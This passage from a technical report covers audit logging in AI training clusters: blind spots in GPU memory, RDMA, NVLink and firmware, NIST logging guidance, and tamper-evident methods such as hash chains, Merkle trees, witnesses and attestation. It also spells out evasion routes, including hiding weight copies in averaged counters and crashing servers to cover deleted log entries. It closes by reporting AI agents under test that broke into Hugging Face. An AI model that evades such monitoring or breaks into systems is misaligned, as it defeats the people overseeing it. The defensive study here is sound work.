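A large transfer to the internet would still be visible in five-minute averages, but a copy between two servers might not be. Copying two terabytes over RDMA at 400 gigabytes a second takes five seconds and would raise the five-minute average by less than 7 gigabytes a second on ports already busy with training traffic.

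IBM chose these periods for performance monitoring, where last month's data is rarely urgent. Intrusions can take longer to discover, and questions about a model's training may come up a year after the run. Lablup's more recent checkpoint analysis covered 55 days, so that operator evidently kept at least some storage readings longer than a month. Neither account gives a retention period designed for security investigations.

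### What NIST asks operators to log

NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, has low, moderate and high baselines for systems of increasing importance. SP 800-234 adapts the moderate baseline to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page dates the final version to 4 May 2026. That version tailors 60 controls, the same number as the 2025 draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

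The draft left several basic logging controls unchanged. Operators still have to generate audit records, time-stamp them and correlate records from different places. The changes to logging mostly deal with volume:

- Duplicates. A parallel job can log the same event on every server. One program start on 1,000 servers, with eight processes each, produces 8,000 nearly identical records. The draft advises operators to look for duplicates and allows them to log fewer kinds of events if the risk is tolerable.
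- Priorities. The management zone should have the most detailed logs, followed by the access zone, data storage and finally the computing zone.
- Administrators. Cutting back the logging of privileged actions may be riskier than summarizing or discarding other events.
- Overflow. Operators need early warning when logging fails, especially if their servers have no disks and can't store records during an outage. Blue Vela's compute servers load their operating system into memory and can return to a clean copy within minutes. That is useful for repairs, but it could erase any log held only in memory.
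- Retention. Operators can keep different logs for different periods, depending on how sensitive and useful they are.
- Fast traffic. Large data flows can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools. Operators may inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues without delay.

Removing duplicates can discard the record an investigator wants. For example, if 7,999 processes start with the same command and one starts with a different command, a summary that keeps one example and a count could omit the different one.

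The order of priorities also suits some intrusions better than others. It ranks records of logins and administrators' actions high, and these would help detect the theft at 01:50 and 02:05. But the strongest evidence that somebody read the checkpoint comes at 02:14 from the storage and computing zones, the two lowest priorities. An operator that trains valuable models has good reason to move checkpoint storage up the list, and the draft tells operators to allocate logging according to risk.

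For details, the draft referred operators to M-21-31, a 2021 White House memorandum on logging by federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew that memorandum in May 2026, the same month NIST published the final overlay. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the replacement calls for a more risk-based approach and tries to limit costs. Agencies must now submit plans for continuous monitoring and for investigating threats. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) measures their progress in four areas: system inventory, planning, log collection and retention. It also requires them to give logs to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, after a known or suspected break-in. These rules bind federal agencies, and private AI companies can follow NIST's overlay voluntarily.

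Guo and Tomlinson's draft for AI data centers, SP 800-239, covers more of the AI-specific records, including prompts, responses and data transfers. It also recommends using the access and version history of data and models to trace their origins and detect anomalies, but gives little detail on how to do this. Neither draft specifies how often to take readings or how long to keep them.

The Foundation for American Innovation looked for such gaps in widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001. It concluded that their authors hadn't designed them for AI training, though many of their controls still apply. Several of its findings affect the search for an intrusion:

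- The standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets. A monitoring system built on them may treat a read of the company's most valuable checkpoint like a read of any other large file.
- The networks that connect GPUs have no points where an operator can inspect or block traffic.
- There is no shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft, checkpoint manipulation or sabotage of a training run. Two companies that suffer the same attack might label it differently, which makes it harder to share a detection rule.
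- The management network receives too little protection, considering that an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster.

The Foundation recommends that operators start from NIST's high baseline, whereas the overlay starts from the moderate one. The high baseline includes AU-12(1), a control for a system-wide audit trail in time order. The overlay's 2025 draft does not list this control, so an operator following the draft would still have to correlate its logs but would not have to build a single timeline from them.

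Both documents also cover rented clusters in less detail. The Foundation's analysis covers data centers with one owner and no tenants, and Guo and colleagues' 2025 draft suggests that systems with many tenants may need their own overlay. In a rented cluster, the tenant typically has the guest's audit log, and the operator has the flow records and the list of hosts. Neither can trace the transfer at 02:20 to a process and a person unless the other shares its logs.

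## What stays unseen when every layer is logged?

Even if the tenant and the operator shared their logs and every system in the cluster recorded as much as it practically could, some events would leave only indirect traces, and a few would leave none. In the table below, "seen" means a layer's records identify the event. "Inferred" means an analyst could suspect it from side effects, such as power draw or traffic volume. "Unseen" means the records would be the same whether or not the event happened.

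| Event | Guest | Hypervisor | GPU counters | Network | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training job starts | Seen | Seen | Inferred | Inferred | Seen |
| A process opens a checkpoint | Seen | Inferred | Unseen | Inferred | Seen |
| A large file leaves for the internet | Inferred | Inferred | Unseen | Seen | Unseen |
| A GPU runs code that nobody declared | Inferred | Unseen | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
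| A program reads data left in GPU memory | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| One server reads another's memory by RDMA | Inferred | Unseen | Inferred | Inferred | Unseen |
| GPUs exchange data over NVLink | Unseen | Unseen | Seen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Somebody alters a BMC's firmware | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Inferred | Inferred |
| A permitted action has a harmful purpose | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

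The table assumes that whole GPUs are passed through to the guest and that the guest's logs have not been falsified. The management column covers the scheduler, login and storage logs as well as the BMC. An intruder with root access could falsify the logs in the guest column. If the guest were a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor could no longer identify the job.

### Code and data in GPU memory

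*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) explains that the server's processor can't monitor a program once it is running on the GPU. Antivirus tools of the time couldn't examine GPU programs before they ran either, because manufacturers kept the GPUs' instruction formats secret. Eight years later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that GPUs, their firmware and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring.

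Logging every memory access on a GPU isn't feasible. A B200 can read its memory at roughly 8 terabytes a second. If it fetched 128 bytes at a time and logged each read in 16 bytes, it would produce a terabyte of log every second. An investigator can therefore learn that a process had the model loaded for six minutes, but not which weights it read or what it calculated from them.

The best available remedy is to record a fingerprint of each GPU program when the driver loads it, and to sample what the GPU runs with a light profiler such as ARGUS, which kept its overhead below 2%. But PyTorch can generate new GPU functions while a job is running, so the operator can't simply compare the fingerprints with a fixed list of approved programs.

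Confidential computing limits who can read GPU memory, but it doesn't supply the missing records. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory because decrypting them at every access would be too slow. The hardware keeps out unauthorized code, but a malicious library that the tenant installed by mistake could still read the weights.

Somebody can also damage a model without touching a file. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which a program disturbed a GPU's memory cells and substantially reduced a model's accuracy. The storage log would contain nothing unusual. Data center GPUs generally have error-correcting memory, which repairs many such changes and counts them. A sudden rise in the count deserves attention, though a failing chip can also cause one.

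### Data left by an earlier tenant

The clearest demonstrations of leftover data are on old hardware. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered pieces of web pages, text from PDF documents and other data from GPU memory after the programs using it had ended. The method also worked between virtual machines with GPU passthrough, because the GPU stayed powered on when one guest shut down, and the next guest received it with the old data still in memory.

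Results from that period depended heavily on the chip. Mittal and colleagues describe an experiment in which one program read GPU memory that another still had reserved. It worked on NVIDIA's Kepler GPUs but not on the earlier Fermi generation. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* reports that manufacturers have since fixed many of these flaws.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested phones, laptops and desktop graphics cards from seven manufacturers for leaks from local memory, a small, fast store that GPU programs use for intermediate results. On some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm devices, one program could read what another had left there. An AMD gaming card leaked about 181 megabytes each time a language model answered a question, enough to reconstruct most of the answer. An NVIDIA gaming card returned only zeros, and NVIDIA confirmed that the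 flaw didn't affect its devices.

None of the devices they tested was a data center GPU. For those, most of the public evidence comes from the manufacturers:

- AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists fixes for the same flaw on its MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X data center GPUs.
- AMD (2026) disclosed that firmware on the MI210, MI300X and MI325X didn't properly clear some registers that guests share. An administrator of one guest could potentially reach them from another. AMD rates the flaw 4.6 out of 10.
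- AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a leak between programs on Radeon desktop cards. AMD doesn't believe that it affects products that use ROCm, the software for its data center GPUs.
- On NVIDIA's H100, a change to the confidential computing setting requires a reset that wipes the memory and registers before the next tenant gets the GPU, according to an article in ACM Queue.

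A test on a gaming card therefore doesn't reliably show whether a data center GPU is vulnerable or safe. Most of these flaws matter when tenants share a GPU at the same time, so the danger to large training runs is smaller than it might seem. A tenant with whole GPUs mainly needs the operator to wipe them before and after the rental. Independent tests of that wipe on current NVIDIA data center GPUs are hard to find.

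Sorensen and Khlaaf point out that GPUs neither check nor log a program's reads of leftover memory, so a tenant who learns of a flaw that exposes this memory can't find out whether anybody used it. AMD released its fix for the shared registers in June 2025, eleven months before it publicly described the flaw. An operator that put off the update during those months had no public warning and no log to check for signs that the flaw had been used.

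Prevention has a fairly small effect on performance. Overwriting 192 gigabytes at the speed of GPU memory takes well under a second. AMD's fix for local memory has a larger effect because it stops programs from running side by side on one GPU and clears registers between them. AMD leaves this mode off by default, so an administrator has to enable it. With it enabled, a training job that runs one process per GPU should lose little speed.

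Proving to somebody else that the memory is empty takes longer. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the checker fills all the memory with known random data and then requests the contents of random locations within a short time limit. If the GPU returns the correct contents in time, the old data must be gone. A server in the example cluster has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, so sending it the data over one 400-gigabit link would take about 31 seconds. Filling the whole cluster through one such link would take almost nine hours. The GPU could instead calculate the data from a short key, but then the calculation has to be too slow to redo within the time limit.

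### Traffic over RDMA and NVLink

A program that uses RDMA goes through the kernel to set up the connection and register the memory it will share, and an audit rule can record that setup. The transfers themselves bypass the kernel, so a server's log has no entry when another server reads its memory.

Sensors at the edge of the cluster miss this traffic too, and an operator can't easily move them inside. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not be feasible at the speeds of AI training. Many of these methods also rely on internet protocols, which InfiniBand, a common type of network for RDMA, doesn't need.

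Counters recover part of the missing information. Every switch port and network card counts the data it sends and receives, and many cards also count incoming RDMA read and write requests. These totals show how much data moved through a port and when, but not the contents, the memory address or the process responsible.

The counters are most useful on servers that should be quiet. If somebody copies the 204-gigabyte model at full speed to one of the 24 spare servers in the example cluster, that server's one-second reading jumps from almost nothing to 204 gigabytes. A copy to a server in the training job is much harder to pick out, because that server's ports may already be carrying hundreds of gigabytes in the same second.

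Reading two counters on each of the 8,192 network ports every second would add about 23 gigabytes of data a day, at 16 bytes a reading. That is less than a quarter of what the GPU classifier's readings need, and an operator can easily collect and store it. Inspecting the traffic itself isn't practical, so the stronger remedy is to restrict which servers can reach each other.

InfiniBand uses partition keys to divide one physical network into separate groups, but the keys only work if somebody configures them correctly. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 25 companies that rent out GPUs. On one cluster, the testers could list 532 servers and other endpoints, including other customers'. On another, the testers' own four servers failed a basic test of communication with each other but could detect 80 machines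 on the network. The article doesn't give the number of companies with each fault, so readers can't tell from it how common these mistakes are.

Partitioning needs no extra hardware, but the second cluster shows that a mistake can stop legitimate work as well as expose other tenants. An operator can reduce that risk by testing from each new tenant's servers which other machines they can reach. Partitions also don't prevent copying between two servers of the same job.

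Traffic over NVLink doesn't pass through the network cards or the RDMA switches. In many systems it stays inside one server, but Guo and Tomlinson note that NVLink can connect GPUs throughout a rack. In such a rack, data can move between servers without changing any counter on the RDMA network. NVIDIA's DCGM software can report the volume on each link with little overhead. Monitoring can't read the contents, and in confidential mode the GPUs encrypt them.

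### Firmware and the BMC

Audit logging begins only after the kernel has loaded, so it can't record earlier actions by the server's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls its hardware. It also misses changes to the BMC, which works independently of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list known BMC weaknesses, including leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and routes from the BMC into the server.

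The BMC's main protection is a separate network, but Nanos and colleagues found BMC networks that tenants could reach. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive part of the data center.

DPUs need similar care because, by default, NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the administrator of the server they are plugged into, and on bare metal that administrator is the tenant. Nanos and colleagues found at least one rented server where the tenant could reach the card's management link. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't remove changes to the card, so the next tenant could get an altered card, and an operator that monitors tenants from its DPUs could be relying on that card's records.

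The usual way to detect altered firmware is to measure it:

1. When the server starts, a component that nobody can modify, called the root of trust, calculates a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware.
2. It stores the fingerprint in a protected chip and starts the firmware.
3. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the kernel.
4. The operator compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. (Attestation adds the hardware's signature, so that somebody else can check them too.)

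This catches some changes much better than others.

| Problem | Does measurement reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody replaced the startup firmware | Yes, at the next start |
| The server runs an old version with a known flaw | Yes, if the approved list leaves that version out |
| An approved version has an unknown flaw | No |
| An intruder changed the code in memory after startup | Usually not |
| Somebody altered a component that nobody measures | No |
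| An intruder uses the BMC with a stolen password | No, because the firmware hasn't changed |

If a server didn't restart during a run as long as IBM's 46-day one, it would have only one set of startup measurements, taken before the run began.

Restarting servers to measure them again wastes a lot of computing time because a large job needs all of them at once. If a restart took ten minutes, the example cluster would lose about 1,400 GPU-hours each time. Measuring servers whenever they restart for repairs wastes much less time, but then the date of each measurement depends on when a server fails.

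Somebody also has to maintain the approved list. A server with a BMC, startup firmware, eight GPUs, eight network cards and a DPU has 19 pieces of firmware, so the example cluster has more than 19,000. They belong to only a few types, but every update changes the expected fingerprint for one type.

Measurement can't detect a stolen BMC password, so an operator needs other records. The operator can route all BMC commands through one gateway that logs them and requires a second form of authentication. It can also install power meters in the racks, which keep working if an intruder falsifies the BMC's readings. The gateway delays administrators during emergencies, and the meters cost money and need calibration.

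### Half the evidence each

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs rent bare metal and generally give the provider read-only access to their systems. This protects the labs from careless or dishonest providers, but it also splits the records between the tenant, which keeps the operating system's logs, and the provider, which keeps the switch counters and the BMC records.

Neither side can hand over all its records, because the provider's can include other customers' activity and the tenant's can include unreleased models and employees' names. In the SemiAnalysis tests, one provider's tenants shared a monitoring system. Its dashboard was supposed to show each tenant only its own data, but the access key behind the dashboard could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The customers included banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. The testers could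 also see "tenants of tenants", the customers of companies that had rented GPUs and resold them. When GPUs are resold this way, investigators need records from three parties.

A practical remedy is for the provider and tenant to agree, before any incident, which questions each will answer. In the earlier theft example, the provider could ask which account on server 412 opened the connection to the unknown destination at 02:20. The tenant would search its log and return the time, process and account, without revealing anything about the model. Both sides would have to synchronize their clocks, use the same job numbers and keep their logs for the same period. The provider would also need a separate log store for each tenant, with its own access key.

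Most of the cost is staff, legal work and extra storage. The arrangement works when the provider and the tenant both want to catch an intruder. If the provider suspects the tenant, the tenant can refuse to answer or give a false answer.

### Permitted actions with a harmful purpose

Better engineering could narrow all the gaps discussed so far, although some of it would be expensive. But even a perfect record of permitted actions wouldn't show why somebody took them.

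Suppose a researcher deletes 3% of the files in a training dataset. She may be removing duplicates, may have chosen the wrong folder, or may want to weaken the model. In each case the log contains the same account, command and number of files. Guo and Tomlinson count deliberate sabotage and accidents, such as unintentional data leaks, as insider threats.

An operator can learn more by asking the researcher to give a reason before acting. If the researcher writes "removing duplicates", a colleague can check whether copies of the deleted files exist elsewhere. If there are none, the log contains a false statement as well as a deletion, which is much better evidence of sabotage or a mistake. Keeping old versions of the data also lets the operator undo the damage, though it takes more storage.

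Approvals take a lot of time. If a cluster's users made 100 requests a day and each took ten minutes to review, the operator would need about 17 hours of review a day, or roughly two full-time employees, who would probably become less careful as the day went on. An operator can limit reviews to a few actions, such as exporting weights, deleting training data and changing the code of a large run. But some of the reasons users give are hard to test. A saboteur could say "I wanted to see whether it would help", which is also a normal explanation for an experiment.

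An operator can at least keep every instruction an AI agent receives. These records can help the operator determine whether a person or a hidden command told the agent to act, but they may not explain why it did something nobody asked for. An agent can also make requests much faster than people can review them.

An operator that conceals a training run grants all the permissions itself, so every entry in its logs can be authorized and accurate. To detect the run, an outsider would have to compare the operator's declarations with what its GPUs did.

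## How can later changes to a log be detected?

Anyone who relies on a log, whether to trace a theft or to check an operator's declarations, needs to know whether somebody has changed it since. Cryptography can answer part of that question. It helps to separate four properties that a log can have:

- Unaltered: each record still has the content it had when the system wrote it.
- Complete: every event that belongs in the log is there.
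- Correctly timed: the events happened at the times, and in the order, that the log gives.
- True when written: the record described the event accurately in the first place.

In the theft described earlier, the storage log recorded that an account read a checkpoint at 02:14. An intruder could set back the server's clock beforehand, or change the account name or delete the entry afterwards. An intruder who already controlled the storage server could also make it record that a different file was read, so the entry would be false when it was written.

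### Hash chains

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. If one letter of the data changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value, h_0.

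Suppose a log has three records, and an intruder edits the second so that it names a harmless file. (The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.)

| Record | Hash stored in the log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 01:50, account kim logs in | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2. 02:14, kim reads `step-9000`, edited to `readme.txt` | 90ab | 27f4 |
| 3. 02:47, kim's job ends | d733 | e810 |

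Someone who recalculates the chain gets 27f4 where the log has 90ab. The third record fails too, although nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the second. Removing a record from the middle or swapping two records breaks the chain in the same way.

However, calculating the hashes requires no secret, so an intruder who can write to the whole log can replace the stored hashes with recalculated ones and make the chain consistent again. The edit is then detectable only if somebody kept the old final hash, d733, where the intruder couldn't reach it. Deleting the third record is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain.

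### Keys that the server erases

One remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a computer calculates from data and a secret key. Nobody without the key can calculate the right tag for different data. But the server needs the key to write its log, so an intruder who becomes root can find the key in memory.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, get around this by changing the key after every record. In simplified form:

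1. Before logging starts, the server and a trusted machine share a first key, A_0.
2. For record j, the server extends the hash chain and calculates a tag on the new hash with the current key, A_j.
3. It calculates the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and overwrites A_j.

A hash function can't be reversed, so an intruder who finds the current key can't compute earlier ones. An intruder who becomes root at 02:05 can forge everything from then on, including the 02:14 entry on a server they control, but not the login at 01:50 or the commands that led to root. The full scheme also encrypts each record with a key derived from A_j, so the intruder can't read old entries either, which protects any passwords in logged command lines.

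The trusted machine still has A_0 and can derive every later key. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out that to check a late record, the machine has to derive all the earlier keys first. This is a minor limitation, since at ten million hashes a second, the keys for a billion records would take under two minutes. A bigger one is that anyone who holds A_0 can forge the log as well as check it. The scheme therefore suits an operator checking its own servers better than two companies in a dispute.

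*EmLog* (2017) describes a similar method, proposed by Bellare and Yee, in which the key changes at regular intervals. If the key changes every minute and an intruder arrives 40 seconds into an interval, the intruder can forge the records from those 40 seconds.

Erasing keys protects the content of old records better than it protects the completeness of the log. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes that an intruder can still remove entries from the end, since the remaining entries all have valid tags. The intruder can't add valid entries after the cut, because that would take a key the server has erased, so the deletion can be detected if the log should still be growing but has stopped. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also closes each log with a special final entry.

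A log also lacks a final entry when its server crashes, so an intruder who deletes the end of a log can crash the server to disguise the deletion. Training servers fail so often that one more crash might not attract attention.

Later designs combine all the tags into one running total, which no longer matches if any record is missing. According to *EmLog*, a researcher found attacks on two variants of the best-known of these designs that recovered the secret key and allowed forgery.

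### What signing costs

A tag protects a record only if the server calculates the tag before an intruder takes over. Ordinary audit tools can leave records queued in memory for up to a second, so newer loggers calculate the tag inside the kernel, before the record joins the queue.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* tested this approach under heavy load with its own system, Nitro. Nitro runs as eBPF programs and gives each processor core a separate key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. It also periodically saves an encrypted copy of each tag. These copies let an auditor find roughly where tampering began and prevent an intruder from restoring an old tag to hide deleted entries.

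The tests ran in virtual machines with 36 processor cores, with 16 threads generating activity, and the developers repeated each one 30 times.

| Logger | Records lost, mail-server test | Records lost, compiling the Linux kernel | Records lost, worst of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, which adds tags to auditd | 94% | 31% | 98% |
| eAudit with tags added | 36% | 10% | 52% |
| eAudit without tags | 1.9% | 0% | 4.9% |
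| Nitro | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% |

QuickLog2 also used 16% to 895% extra processor time. Nitro's developers report an improvement of 10 to 25 times over existing systems in these tests, and of 2 to 10 times with everyday programs such as a web browser. eAudit was fast without tags, but adding them made it lose a third of its records in the mail-server test. Evidently, a logger and its cryptographic method have to be designed together for the result to be both fast and sound.

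The figures for plain eAudit conflict with the two earlier studies that found no losses. The load and hardware differed, so an operator should measure losses on its own servers. None of the tests involved GPUs.

Losses also make it harder to tell an accident from an attack. If a logger tags a record and then drops it because a buffer is full, the running tag should fail to match, just as if an intruder had deleted the record. An operator that often gets such mismatches may start to ignore them.

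A variant called Nitro-R discards near-duplicate records before tagging the rest. This removed 88% of the records in the stress tests and about half with everyday programs, and reduced overhead by a further 24% and 11% on average, respectively. Its developers recommend the full version where integrity matters more, such as in critical infrastructure, and this probably applies to a cluster that trains valuable models.

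### Merkle trees

To prove that one record belongs to a hash chain, the operator must supply everything between that record and a hash the checker trusts. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that the proof could take 800 megabytes for a random event in a log of 80 million. Their system, which arranges the hashes as a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

In a Merkle tree, the log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. A tree for eight records looks like this:

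```
                    root
               /            \
          abcd                efgh
         /    \              /    \
       ab      cd          ef      gh
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d      e    f  g    h
     1    2  3    4      5    6  7    8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose a checker has record 3 and a root she trusts. The operator sends her the hashes d, ab and efgh. She hashes record 3 to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result matches her root, record 3 is in the log and unaltered. She learns nothing about the content of the other seven records.

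Doubling the number of records in the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For 2^30 records, a little over a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. If every server in the example cluster produced 39 records a second, like the server in NVIDIA's example, the cluster would produce that many records in about seven and a half hours.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log only adds records to an older one. Suppose the checker saved the root when the log had six records, and it now has eight. The operator sends her the hashes abcd, ef and gh, each named for the records it covers. She combines the first two to recalculate the old root, then uses all three to calculate the new one. If the results match her saved root and the operator's new root, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first six records. For 2^30 records, this proof needs at most 31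 hashes.

Certificate Transparency, a public system for checking the certificates that identify websites, uses both proofs. *RFC 9162*, its specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that the logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate but don't stop an authority from issuing one. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise to include the certificate. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that in newer logs based on the same idea, users check the inclusion proof instead of relying on the promise.

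The method is fast enough for a large cluster. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core when it signed a new root for every event, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. At the rate above, the example cluster would produce about 40,000 events a second. It could divide them among several logs, or sign one root a second and leave the newest records briefly unprotected.

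Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. An operator could therefore discard detailed readings after 30 days, as IBM did, without making the rest of the log suspect.

These checks work only if the checker has a genuine root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. Crosby and Wallach also point out that a logger who knows nobody will audit a record can change it without being caught.

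Some commercial logs require the customer to trust the company that runs them. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs cloud API calls, provides digests for checking that records are unaltered, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the customer still has to trust Amazon as the operator. That trust is reasonable when the suspect is one of the customer's employees, but not when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

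### Write-once storage and outside witnesses

The methods described so far can detect a deletion but can't prevent it or recover the deleted record. Schneier and Kelsey write that this requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Today, operators usually use a storage system that blocks deletion of a file before a set date, even by an administrator.

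Crosby and Wallach caution that write-once products are secure only if they work correctly. A software flaw, or an administrator who can move the storage system's clock forward, could defeat the lock. The operator also can't delete records early to free space, which is a problem for bulky records such as detailed system call logs.

The operator could instead lock only the Merkle roots, which needs less storage. One signed root a second, at about 200 bytes each, would take up about 17 megabytes a day. The operator could then detect any later change to the full log, but would need another copy of the log to recover what was lost.

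A witness is an independent party that checks and signs the log's roots. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how one works:

1. The log sends the witness its newest root and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks that the new root only extends the last one it signed.
3. If so, it adds its own signature, called a cosignature.

One honest witness is enough to show that the log has only grown. Users can require cosignatures from several witnesses to rule out the operator showing different versions to different people. With 15 witnesses and 10 required cosignatures, two conflicting versions would need 20 cosignatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. If users required only eight, one dishonest witness would be enough to deceive them. If they required seven, the operator could deceive them without any dishonest witnesses by showing each version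 to a different group.

Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 devices built for this purpose. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so the network is less independent than one might expect from 15 devices.

Witnesses receive only hashes and the size of the log, so a GPU operator could use them without revealing much more than how busy the cluster is. A provider and a tenant that keep separate logs could witness each other's. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a similar arrangement within one organization, with servers regularly writing each other's latest hash into their own logs. This helps less if an intruder can take over all the servers at once.

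Witnesses can also help show when an entry was added. An ordinary record takes its time from the server's clock, which an administrator can change. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* specifies a format for witness signatures that includes the time of signing. If a witness cosigned a root at 02:15 and that root covers the checkpoint entry, the entry was in the log by then.

The operator can also establish the earliest time a record could have entered the log by writing each cosignature into the log as a new record. Nobody can predict a cosignature, so every version of the log that contains one must be later than it. If witnesses sign every minute, the earliest and latest possible times for a record's entry are about a minute apart. The event itself could have happened earlier, because a server could hold a record back for an hour before submitting it.

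### From a chip key to a signed report

Attestation answers a different question: which software was running on the machine that wrote the log? It builds on measured boot, the chain of startup fingerprints described earlier. The chip that stores them, often a trusted platform module (TPM), combines them in a register that startup software can't set directly. It can only extend the register's value:

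new value = H(old value || fingerprint)

The chip also keeps a hash chain, but an attacker can't rewrite this one because its old value exists only inside the chip and resets only when the machine restarts. Altered firmware that runs later can add fingerprints but can't remove its own.

To get a signed report, a checker typically goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer has put a unique private key in the chip and issued a certificate for the matching public key.
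2. The checker sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the register values together with that number, either with its built-in key or with another key that the built-in one vouches for.
4. The checker verifies the certificate and the signature. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of one from last month.
5. She compares the register values with those of approved software.

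Recent NVIDIA data center GPUs, starting with the H100, can produce such reports themselves. Each GPU has its own key, and its report contains measurements of its firmware and settings. The checker compares these measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values and confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate.

For a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, she also needs a report from the processor and evidence that both chips belong to the same guest. The whole example cluster would need 8,192 GPU reports and at least 1,024 server reports, so software would have to check them.

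Attestation can also strengthen a log. AMD's attestation reports for confidential guests have a 64-byte field that the guest can fill with any data. If the guest puts its latest Merkle root there, the report's signature ties that root to a guest that started with particular software. A checker who has approved that software then has some reason to believe that it wrote the log as designed.

A valid report still leaves a lot unproved about what happens next:

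- The signature may be a minute old, but most of the measurements still date from startup, so they usually miss a later break-in.
- Approved software can do unapproved things. A standard PyTorch installation produces the same measurements whichever training script it runs, unless someone arranges to measure the script too.
- A GPU's report identifies its firmware but not its work, so it looks the same whether the GPU is training the declared model, training another one or doing nothing.
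- Somebody who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports.

Linux can narrow the first two gaps by measuring programs and chosen files as it opens them and extending the chip's register each time. But the kernel takes these measurements, so an intruder who controls it can stop further ones. The measurements also show only what the kernel loaded, not what programs then did with it.

### Which method gives which property

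| Method | Unaltered | Complete | Correctly timed | True when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Only if the attacker can't rewrite it | No | Order only, with the same condition | No |
| Erased keys | For records before the break-in | Reveals gaps, but not always a missing end | Order only, before the break-in | No |
| Merkle tree with a trusted root | Yes, for records under that root | Reveals removals, but not events never logged | Order of entry only | No |
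| Write-once storage | Yes, if the device works | Keeps what it receives | Time of arrival, if its clock is right | No |
| Witnesses | Yes, for cosigned roots | Reveals removals after cosigning | Limits on the time of entry | No |
| Attestation | No | No | Shows that the report is new | Identifies the software that started, not its accuracy |

The "complete" column covers only recorded events, because cryptography can reveal that a record has disappeared, but an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Even a perfectly preserved audit log won't contain most of what the GPUs did. An operator can make one kind of gap visible by regularly logging the kernel's count of dropped records. A count of zero means that the queue didn't overflow, but the audit rules may still have missed events.

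The methods in the table can't show that a record was accurate when it was written. If NVML reports 0% utilization for a busy GPU, a Merkle tree protects the wrong reading just as it would a correct one. A hash of the training data shows which data the operator declared, but not whether the GPUs used it. An operator that wants to conceal a run can write false entries from the start, and every hash, tag and cosignature will still be valid.

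Prompt cosigning makes it harder to keep a false record consistent with other logs. Suppose the scheduler, the storage system, the switches and the BMCs all have their log roots cosigned every minute. Someone who falsely reports a busy server as idle must also falsify its power readings and network counters within that minute, before knowing which of them an investigator will compare. Without the cosignatures, they could wait for the investigator's questions and edit the logs to fit.

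## What did the logs show in real incidents?

Companies rarely publish enough about an intrusion for outsiders to tell which records helped and which were missing. One exception is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies had records of the attack and later published detailed accounts.

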